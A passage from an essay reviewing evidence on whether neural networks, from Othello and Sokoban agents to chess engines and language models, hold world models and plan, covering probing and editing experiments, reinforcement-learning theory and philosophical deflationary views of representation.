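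Longer sequences reveal more, because any two different states eventually allow different sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. In the *compression* test, the model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. In the *distinction* test, it should allow different continuations after two histories that lead to different states, and those continuations should be correct for each state.

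They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions between the 4,580 intersections on a map of Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another from routes varied to imitate the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections. The *Quanta* report in the first section was about these networks.

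Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, and the network had to continue the route from there. They ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on games from human championships. In the table, probe accuracy is for whole intersections in Manhattan and single squares in Othello. The last column gives the share of routes or games that stayed legal when each step had a 10 per cent chance of a detour.

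| Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

A probe could find the taxi's position more than 90 per cent of the time in networks that almost always failed after a few detours. Even a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step cut the first network's share of legal routes from 99 to 69 per cent. Training on random walks or random games made networks much more robust, probably because such data includes the unusual positions that detours lead to. The version of Othello-GPT in the main editing experiments passes all these tests, so it uses the board that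 a probe can read from it.

The random-walk network is harder to judge. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions and got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so the network's mistakes weren't just noise. But this was also the network that coped almost perfectly with a 10 per cent chance of a detour. Its compression score of 0.50 also comes from a severe test, in which a state fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations, which can be dozens of turns long, is acceptable after one of two histories leading to that state but not after the other. On a test of the next turn alone, the network scores 100 per cent. Vafa and colleagues call all three networks "incoherent", but the word fits the first two better than the third.

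They found a similar gap in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues determined the answer, but its compression score was 0.21. It often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after another set with the same implications.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A network might track the state well enough for the task it was trained on but make no use of that state when it learns a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Newton's theory explains such orbits by a force between the sun and each planet,

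$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the size of this force, and then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a system that worked from the right state.

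Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They trained each network on many small sets of examples that gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, then checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.70 after learning Othello and 0.71 without having learned it. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. When they trained a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct boards. They concluded that the network was recovering "enough of" the board for its original task.

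This is compatible with the editing results. A probe that classifies 99.6 per cent of squares correctly will still make at least one mistake on more than a fifth of boards, assuming that its errors are independent. A network can also have a usable board and fail the new test, because to pass it must rely only on the board when it learns something new. The activations of an Othello network also carry information about which moves the players made, and further training can use that instead. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to train a network to report what it represents, because the training may not use the representation they have in mind.

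Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with gravity to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network and found that it had only partly learned this ($R^2$ of 0.86). A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters. A network that can't reliably represent distances is very unlikely to represent a force that depends on them.

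When Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors didn't build up, the network learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

Both versions model how the planets move, and both can be accurate for an undisturbed planet. But if a rocket pushed the planet, a network that extends an ellipse through all the past positions should predict wrongly until it has enough positions from the new orbit, while one that calculates the force from the last few positions should adjust almost at once. A limit on how many past positions the network could use, rather than accurate prediction, determined which version it learned.

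Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and ten values of the force, and asked it to fill in the other 440 without telling it that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test was small and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Language models that read a map and don't use it

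*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies more recent language models with a task that requires a new map each time. The researchers place fruits on a hidden grid, for example four by four, and show the model only a random walk over it, such as "apple, lime, fig". They then give a few pairs of fruits that each show a move of two steps to the right, and ask where the same move leads from another fruit. Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues reported that both open and closed models failed at this, even when they had built an internal representation of the grid.

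Matsutani and colleagues put complete worked examples before the question, each with the fruits in different places, and this improved the results of nine models from seven families. In the models they probed, they could read which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without the examples, but the examples moved the representation of the grid to a different part of the activations. Erasing this representation made the models' answers worse by a larger margin when the prompt included worked examples, even after allowing for the damage that any erasure does. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a language model will use the information the probe reads, and whether the model uses it can change with the prompt.

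Erasing the grid shows that it contributes to the answer, but the structured-model claim requires more. To support it, one would have to swap two fruits in the activations and check that the model answered correctly for the altered grid. Balcells and colleagues came closer to this when they edited belief states, as described in the previous section, but they tested only the next prediction.

### Is the editing test circular?

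Richens and colleagues warn that editing tests risk circular reasoning. They reason that behaving consistently under edits amounts to performing well under interventions, which already requires a causal model of the world according to a theorem by Richens and Everitt.

But an edit can fail, as Agent A showed, so researchers test for consistency instead of assuming it. Real networks can fail too. Hazineh and colleagues found that shallow Othello networks didn't use the board state that a probe could read from them.

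Editing a system's internal variables also differs from intervening on the world. Agent B on the ring responds correctly when we change its counter, but walks into the wall when someone bricks up a passage. The theorem concerns changes to the environment, whereas an editing experiment changes a few variables inside the system. Successful edits are evidence that the system has a model of those variables, which is much less than a causal model of the world.

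The objection does apply when consistency is a premise. Richens and colleagues raise it while discussing how to recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model from its behaviour. This requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its model, which, as they rightly note, assumes that it has one. A milder version of the problem arises when researchers generalise. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time on 2,000 boards, and anyone who concludes that the network would respond correctly to any change is assuming part of what the experiment was supposed to show.

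Researchers also have some freedom in choosing their edits. Li and colleagues tried starting their edits at different layers and reported the layer that worked best. With enough freedom, someone could find a change that produces almost any output. A later section discusses the extreme case, in which researchers can use an unrestricted mapping to find any algorithm in any network. Simple edits such as those of Nanda and colleagues reduce this risk, and so do tests on boards that can't occur in a real game.

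Richens and colleagues separately object that a trained probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. I find this objection stronger. It partly applies to the first Othello probe, which had to combine "mine" and "yours" with whose turn it was. The linear probes do much less computation of their own.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in a single layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer changed it back, presumably because the network was still using the original list of moves. The edit held only when they repeated it in later layers. Someone who edited only one layer would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the board.

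## Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning as a test case

Othello-GPT's training never rewarded winning, so it did little to encourage working out where moves would lead. Reinforcement learning does encourage this. Researchers divide its methods into model-free and model-based, but that division doesn't settle which systems the planning claim is true of. "Model-free" describes how a system was trained, and researchers have found planning inside a network trained that way.

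### Stored values and computed values

A model-free learner stores estimates of how good its actions are. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can from then on. After each move the agent receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new state $s'$ and adjusts its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

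The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest stored number, without predicting where that action will lead.

A model-based learner estimates the transition function and the rewards, and calculates the value of an action when it needs to choose. The simplest calculation looks one step ahead:

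$$\text{value of } a = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\left[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $V(s')$ is how good it is to be in $s'$.

On the six-cell ring, suppose the goal is always cell 4, arriving there earns 1 point, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A fully trained Q-learner in cell 2 has a value of 0.9 for going up and 0.729 for going down. If we block the passage between 3 and 4 with a wall, the agent still walks to cell 3 and into the wall. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each bump lowers the value of going up from 3 by only 5 per cent, so the agent turns back only after five bumps. It then shuttles between 2 and 3 for a while, because its value for going up from 2 is still too high.

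Agent C, which searches a transition table, takes the long way round as soon as we correct two entries. A model helps an agent adapt only if the agent also recalculates what follows from it. One-step look-ahead with the old values of $V$ wouldn't be enough, because staying put in cell 3 would be worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and turning back only 0.81. The agent would keep walking into the wall even though its transition function was correct.

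This description applies to a Q-learner that stores its values in a table. Modern model-free agents use large neural networks, which can learn any computation that earns reward. Such a network might learn to predict the effects of its actions internally, without being designed to.

### The two-step task

Psychologists wanted to tell the two strategies apart in people, whose internals they can't easily edit. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task for this purpose. In each round, a person picks one of two options, say left or right. Left leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and to state Y 30 per cent of the time, and right does the opposite. X and Y each offer a chance of winning money, and these chances drift slowly during the experiment. (In the real task X and Y each present a further choice,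 which we can ignore.)

Suppose someone picks left, ends up in Y through the rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner raises its value for left, because left came before the win, and picks left again. A planner raises its value for Y and switches to right, because right leads to Y more reliably.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5, a win moves the relevant estimate halfway to 1, and a loss moves it halfway to 0. After the win, the planner's estimate is 0.75 for Y and still 0.5 for X. Its value for left is therefore $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$, and its value for right is 0.675. The table gives the values of left and right after each possible result of picking left.

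| Transition and result | Model-free: left, right | Planner: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Common, win | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.675, 0.575 |
| Common, loss | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.325, 0.425 |
| Rare, win | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.575, 0.675 |
| Rare, loss | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.425, 0.325 |

The two strategies favor the same choice after common transitions and different choices after rare ones. Daw and colleagues found that both strategies influenced people's choices. A brain signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both, though the researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free learning.

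*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations of this task in which planners performed no better than model-free learners. Selection for good performance therefore wouldn't favour planners, which is a problem for any selection theorem meant to show that success requires planning. Planning is more worthwhile in a later version of the task, which *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also analyses.

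The disagreement after rare transitions also isn't proof of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that, under certain conditions, model-free strategies can pass for model-based ones. To see how, let a model-free learner's description of its state include where it ended up last time and whether it won. Because the chances of winning drift slowly, a win in Y means that Y is probably still the better place to be, so going right tends to pay. The learner finds this out by trial and error and ends up with four habits:

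- after a win in X, go left;
- after a loss in X, go right;
- after a win in Y, go right;
- after a loss in Y, go left.

These match the planner's choices in every row of the table, but the learner doesn't use the 70 and 30 per cent when it chooses.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that blocks this strategy by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that left starts leading mostly to Y. A planner that notices the reversal changes its response to a win in Y, but the four habits now lead to the wrong choice. But a learner with a longer memory could form habits that account for reversals if it had met enough of them in training. Each change to the task rules out a particular alternative to planning, but that alternative can become viable again if the state description includes more information.

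### The successor representation

Some learners belong fully to neither family. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, and let $T$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy. The *successor representation* is the matrix

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}.$$

Each entry of $M$ is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to one state if it starts from another, with later visits discounted. If $r$ lists the reward in each state, the state values are $V = Mr$. The agent can learn $M$ from experience, much as a Q-learner learns its values, and then calculate $V$ with one multiplication.

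Suppose an agent always walks through three rooms in order and then stops, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The row of $M$ for room 1 is $(1, 0.9, 0.81)$, so a prize of 10 in room 3 makes room 1 worth 8.1. If we tell the agent that the prize is now in room 2, the value of room 1 changes to 9 without another walk. But if we lock the door between rooms 2 and 3 instead, $M$ still contains the 0.81, and the agent will keep valuing room 1 at 8.1 until it has tried the locked door often enough to correct $M$.

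It can also go wrong when rewards change, because $T$ depends on the agent's habits. If the agent has always turned left at a fork, $M$ counts no visits to anything on the right, and a new reward there won't raise the value of the corridor leading to the fork.

In the two-step task, such an agent stores the chances of reaching X and Y after each option: 0.7 and 0.3 for left, 0.3 and 0.7 for right. When a rare transition leads to a reward, the agent switches to the other option, exactly as a planner would, and it fails only when the transition probabilities reverse.

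An observer can recover the transition probabilities from $M$ by computing $T = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$, so the correlation claim is true of the dynamics under the agent's policy. Editing them through $M$ is harder. If the agent moves around our ring at random and stays put when it hits a wall, shutting one passage changes all 36 entries of $M$ but only two entries in C's table. Someone could work out the 36 new numbers, but they would have to do the predicting themselves, as with Agent A's strings of moves.

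### Planning with a model of rewards and values

DeepMind's MuZero clearly plans. As Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, it selects actions by running Monte Carlo tree search on a learned model of its environment. The search tries many sequences of moves inside the model and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

MuZero has an unusual model made up of three networks. The first turns the agent's observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third estimates from each internal state how good the position is and which moves the search is likely to prefer. The networks are trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so the internal state after three imagined moves doesn't have to match the state that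 MuZero would reach after three real ones, or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same expected reward plus discounted value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to a red room worth 10 or a blue room worth 0, with equal probability. A model that always predicts a grey room worth 5 gives the action its correct value despite predicting the wrong outcome, so a planner that uses it makes the same choice as one that uses an accurate model. If a fire makes the red room worthless, the action's value falls to 0, but nobody can correct the model by changing the red room's value, because the model doesn't represent that room.

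MuZero's training only requires a model that is good enough in this sense. So a system can choose actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes even if its predictions leave out everything that doesn't affect its reward, much as an agent can, under the theorems about memory, forget whatever its tasks don't test. Showing that a system plans is therefore not enough to show that its model contains a particular concept that an alignment argument relies on.

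### Sokoban without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game with a standard model-free method, without giving it a simulator or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each laid out like the grid, and runs through them three times before every move.

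The network solved 99 per cent of new levels, while an earlier agent with a built-in model and simulated look-ahead solved 84 per cent in the same set-up. Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour alone, specifically by whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to compute. After training on levels with four boxes, the network lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, it solved about 5 per cent more of them. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps.

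*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training. It then keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the network gets quick enough at medium levels that it no longer needs the time.

Extra time would help many kinds of step-by-step computation, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of this kind. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe saw only the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board, and their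 predictions, drawn on the grid, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. The predictions also got more accurate while the agent stood still.

Bush and colleagues tested the edits on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and on another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used edits of similar size taken from untrained probes.

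| Layer edited | Agent's path | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results establish that the network represents its future moves and acts on them. But Agent A on the ring would also do well on these tests, because its stored string is a list of future moves that we can read and edit, even though A never evaluated that list. The Sokoban edits show more, because the researchers wrote in only the start of the long route and the network filled in the rest. Still, an agent that has already set off along a route may continue out of habit. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans came mostly from examples in which it seemed to drop a bad plan.

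### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) supplied much of what was missing in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out what the network's weights do. The network keeps several grids of numbers, called channels, many of which correspond to a direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

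Some of the weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and mark the first squares of possible routes beside them. Others extend each route one square at a time in its channel's direction, or turn it in another direction. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers that block routes. The weights that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route, so a dead end gradually erases the steps that led to it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

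This includes parts of a transition function. The weights that extend a "right" route encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the network applies them everywhere on the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account by intervening on the network. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing routes active at once. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level, because longer routes no longer faded out.

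Edits through the channels also worked better than edits based on probes. Editing the agent's planned movements through the channels changed its next action as intended in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for probe-based edits. For boxes, the figures were 86 and 83 per cent. The probes had put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

So the planning claim is true of this network, or very nearly. The network predicts where moves lead, rejects routes that fail and chooses between those that remain. Although training gave a small penalty for every step, the network doesn't seem to calculate a route's total penalty, and its route channels don't represent length. It usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

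Sokoban suits this solution unusually well because a grid-shaped network can represent each square at its own position, and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also report planning in a differently designed network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

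Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines tree search with a network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version couldn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

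To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its activations for a single square into a run on the real board, and measured how much less likely the right move became. In the tenth layer, copying the square of the third move typically reduced the right move's log odds by enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying even the most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of this effect on the log odds. They also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

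Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the network's reasoning as parallel.

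Leela is a less clean case than the Sokoban network because it learned to predict the choices of an earlier model's tree search, so it had a planner to imitate. Guez and colleagues had asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. The planning claim doesn't exclude such a network, provided that it also predicts and compares outcomes. But because Leela learned from a planner, it isn't evidence that planning emerges without one.

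Leela also shows that a network can look ahead and then not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead still worked in these cases, since the future squares mattered and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But later layers favoured safer moves, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

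They also checked whether the network had been trained to prefer the safe moves, by running the search that generates Leela's training data. On average the search put 93.1 per cent of its effort on the winning move, so the network was failing at its training objective. This result bears on the planning claim that the system *chooses* its actions by comparing outcomes. On these puzzles, the network contains a working look-ahead mechanism but something else determines its move, so finding a planner inside a system is not enough to predict what the system will do.

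### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it might still prepare for words that come later. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's the plan?* The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model already had a representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

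Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a definition with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and that representation must also cause it to write a suitable lead-up (backward planning). The second condition excludes easy cases such as "The capital of Texas", after which a model may already represent "Austin" but would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

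One study tested five Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same kind of representation in smaller models often corrected their mistakes.

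Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. The models mostly started the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second.

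Maar and colleagues are more positive, concluding that implicit planning is universal after steering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards new rhymes. In one test, they gave models only the second line, without its last word, and let them fill it in. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance without seeing the first line, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

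Part of the disagreement is about where the edit happens. Maar and colleagues edited whichever position and layer worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word changes what the next line has to rhyme with, so the edit would alter the rhyme even if the model had no plan and only referred back to the word when producing the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word of the first line and the line break after it separately. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In every other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, and only replacing the activations at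 the last word worked. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

Even the clearest cases don't establish the planning claim. A model that settles on "rabbit" and writes towards it has a goal and adjusts its steps, but these experiments don't show that it predicts where different openings would lead and chooses the best. The experiments also used models that are small by current standards, and both abilities that Hanna and Ameisen measured improved with model size.

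Language models can also plan in writing, but a written plan is weak evidence about how the model chose. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning played noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. In one position, it wrote out what each player would have to do next and picked the best possible move, but it also wrote that the board had two noughts and one empty square, when it had one nought and six empty squares. If the model had searched from the board it described, it would have found the best move on the real board only by luck.

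### Which tests point to planning

*Before the Choice* (2026) proposes that researchers match every claim about a model's view of its future options to the comparison that would support it, and list the rival explanations that the comparison rules out. The table does this for the planning claim.

| Test | What could pass it without planning |
|---|---|
| The system adapts at once when a transition changes | Habits from training that included such changes |
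| It does better with more time to compute | Any process that improves a guess step by step |
| A probe reads its future moves | Agent A's stored string |
| Editing a future move changes its behaviour | Agent A's stored string |
| It represents options that it doesn't take | Stored scores for each option, as in Q-learning |
| Editing its transition function changes its choice to suit | A successor representation, if the editor recalculates all of $M$ |

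The last test is the hardest to pass by other means, if the edit is small and the system works out the consequences itself. Closing a passage in C's table was such an edit. The equivalent for the Sokoban network would be to write a wall into its internal state where the board has none and see whether its route goes around it. The main edits by Bush and colleagues changed the planned moves instead. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer because they changed the weights that build the routes and got the effects they predicted.

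Passing such a test in some situations doesn't mean that the system plans in others, as Leela's overridden solutions show. *Before the Choice* points out that a state recorded before a model's answer may come after its decision, so a representation of the coming move may only reflect a choice already made. To support the planning claim, researchers need to examine the system while more than one option is still open. Taufeeque and colleagues did this when they observed two equally good routes compete for a few steps before one suppressed the other.

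Failing a test also doesn't prove that a network lacks an accurate world model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that a network can have an accurate map, and use it, while behaving as if the map were incoherent. The network places states that allow the same next actions close together, which limits the damage when it confuses them. It might therefore struggle to tell apart two street corners with the same available turns, and a wrong turn there would come from misreading the map rather than from an error in it.

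## When a model is only an observer's description

Taufeeque and colleagues changed where a Sokoban network pushed its boxes by editing channels that they had labelled "box right", "box down" and so on. The edits would have changed the route whatever the channels were called, so a sceptic could accept every experiment of this kind and still deny that the network represents boxes.

### Three strengths of deflation

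The deflationary reading turns that doubt into a general view, which people hold in three strengths.

- *Content deflation*: the causal structure inside the system is real, but an observer decides what it is about.
- *Instrumentalism*: talk of models is only a tool for predicting what the system will do.
- *Correlation only*: some internal states vary with the world, and there is nothing more to find.

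Frances Egan defends content deflation in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. Egan separates a representation's vehicle, the physical state that has causal effects, from its content, which is what the state is about. When a fly passes, some state in a frog's brain triggers its tongue. Philosophers have argued about whether that state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how its visual system works, but the neurons do the same thing either way. In a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

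Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't find the vehicles without assigning contents first. A neuroscientist looks for activity that correlates with a chosen variable, such as the onset of a cue, and keeps revising both the variable and the choice of neurons. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's view will turn into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or realism about both.

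Othello-GPT illustrates the problem. Nanda and colleagues found an accurate linear probe only when they labeled discs by whether they were "mine", meaning the current player's, rather than by whether they were black. This labeling helped them find the right directions in the activations, but the effect of editing those directions didn't depend on what anyone called them.

Daniel Dennett's early work is close to instrumentalism. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counted as an intentional system if people could usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it was rational, whether or not it "really" had beliefs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) defends a stronger view, "mild realism". On this view, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list, even if nobody has found that description. If two people find different patterns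 in the same data and both get rich by betting on them, neither has to be wrong. Dennett contrasts this with Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.

By Dennett's standard, even Agent A's behaviour has a real pattern, because the description "it keeps track of its position and takes the shorter way round" is far shorter than A's table would be on a large ring. The description summarises A's behaviour very well, but it is false as an account of how A produces that behaviour.

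The correlation-only view draws on work about behaviour without models. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their controllers were made up of parallel units that each dealt directly with the world through perception and action, instead of passing representations to one another. Enactivists, who trace meaning to an organism's need to maintain itself, also tend to be wary of internal models. Brooks's robots are good evidence that some competent behaviour needs no model. The claim that no system ever has more than correlations is much stronger, and experiments can refute it for particular networks, as the Othello edits did.

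### Beliefs read off a thermostat

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can describe any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The theorem assumes nothing beyond a minimal definition of regulation, though it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It applies to a thermostat that controls a room's temperature as well as to an organism that regulates its own body temperature.

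Say a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step the thermostat reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "hot" at 22°C or above, and "mild" in between. A cold reading switches the heater on, a hot one switches it off, and a mild one leaves it as it was.

The observer first chooses a *good set* $G$, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Suppose we want the room to stay between 19 and 22 degrees. With two heater states and four temperatures, $G$ has eight members.

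Two of the eight lead straight to failure. If the heater is on at 22 degrees, the room goes to 23, and if it is off at 19, the room goes to 18. The other six form a loop: on at 19, 20 and 21, then off at 22, 21 and 20, then on at 19 again. They make up a *regulating set* $R$, a non-empty set inside $G$ that the system cannot leave once it is in it. By definition, an agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

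We can now read the thermostat's "beliefs" off $R$. For each agent state $x$, the *belief map* lists the environment states $y$ that occur with it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}.$$

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. When the heater is off, it "believes" that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22. Each "belief" is a set of possible temperatures without probabilities.

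To count as beliefs, they also have to change sensibly as evidence comes in. The table compares the thermostat with a person who starts from the same belief, knows how the room works and sees the same reading.

| Heater | Belief | Reading | What the person could infer | New heater state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | Mild | 20 or 21 | On: 19, 20 or 21 |
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | Hot | 22 | Off: 20, 21 or 22 |
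| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | Mild | 20 or 21 | Off: 20, 21 or 22 |
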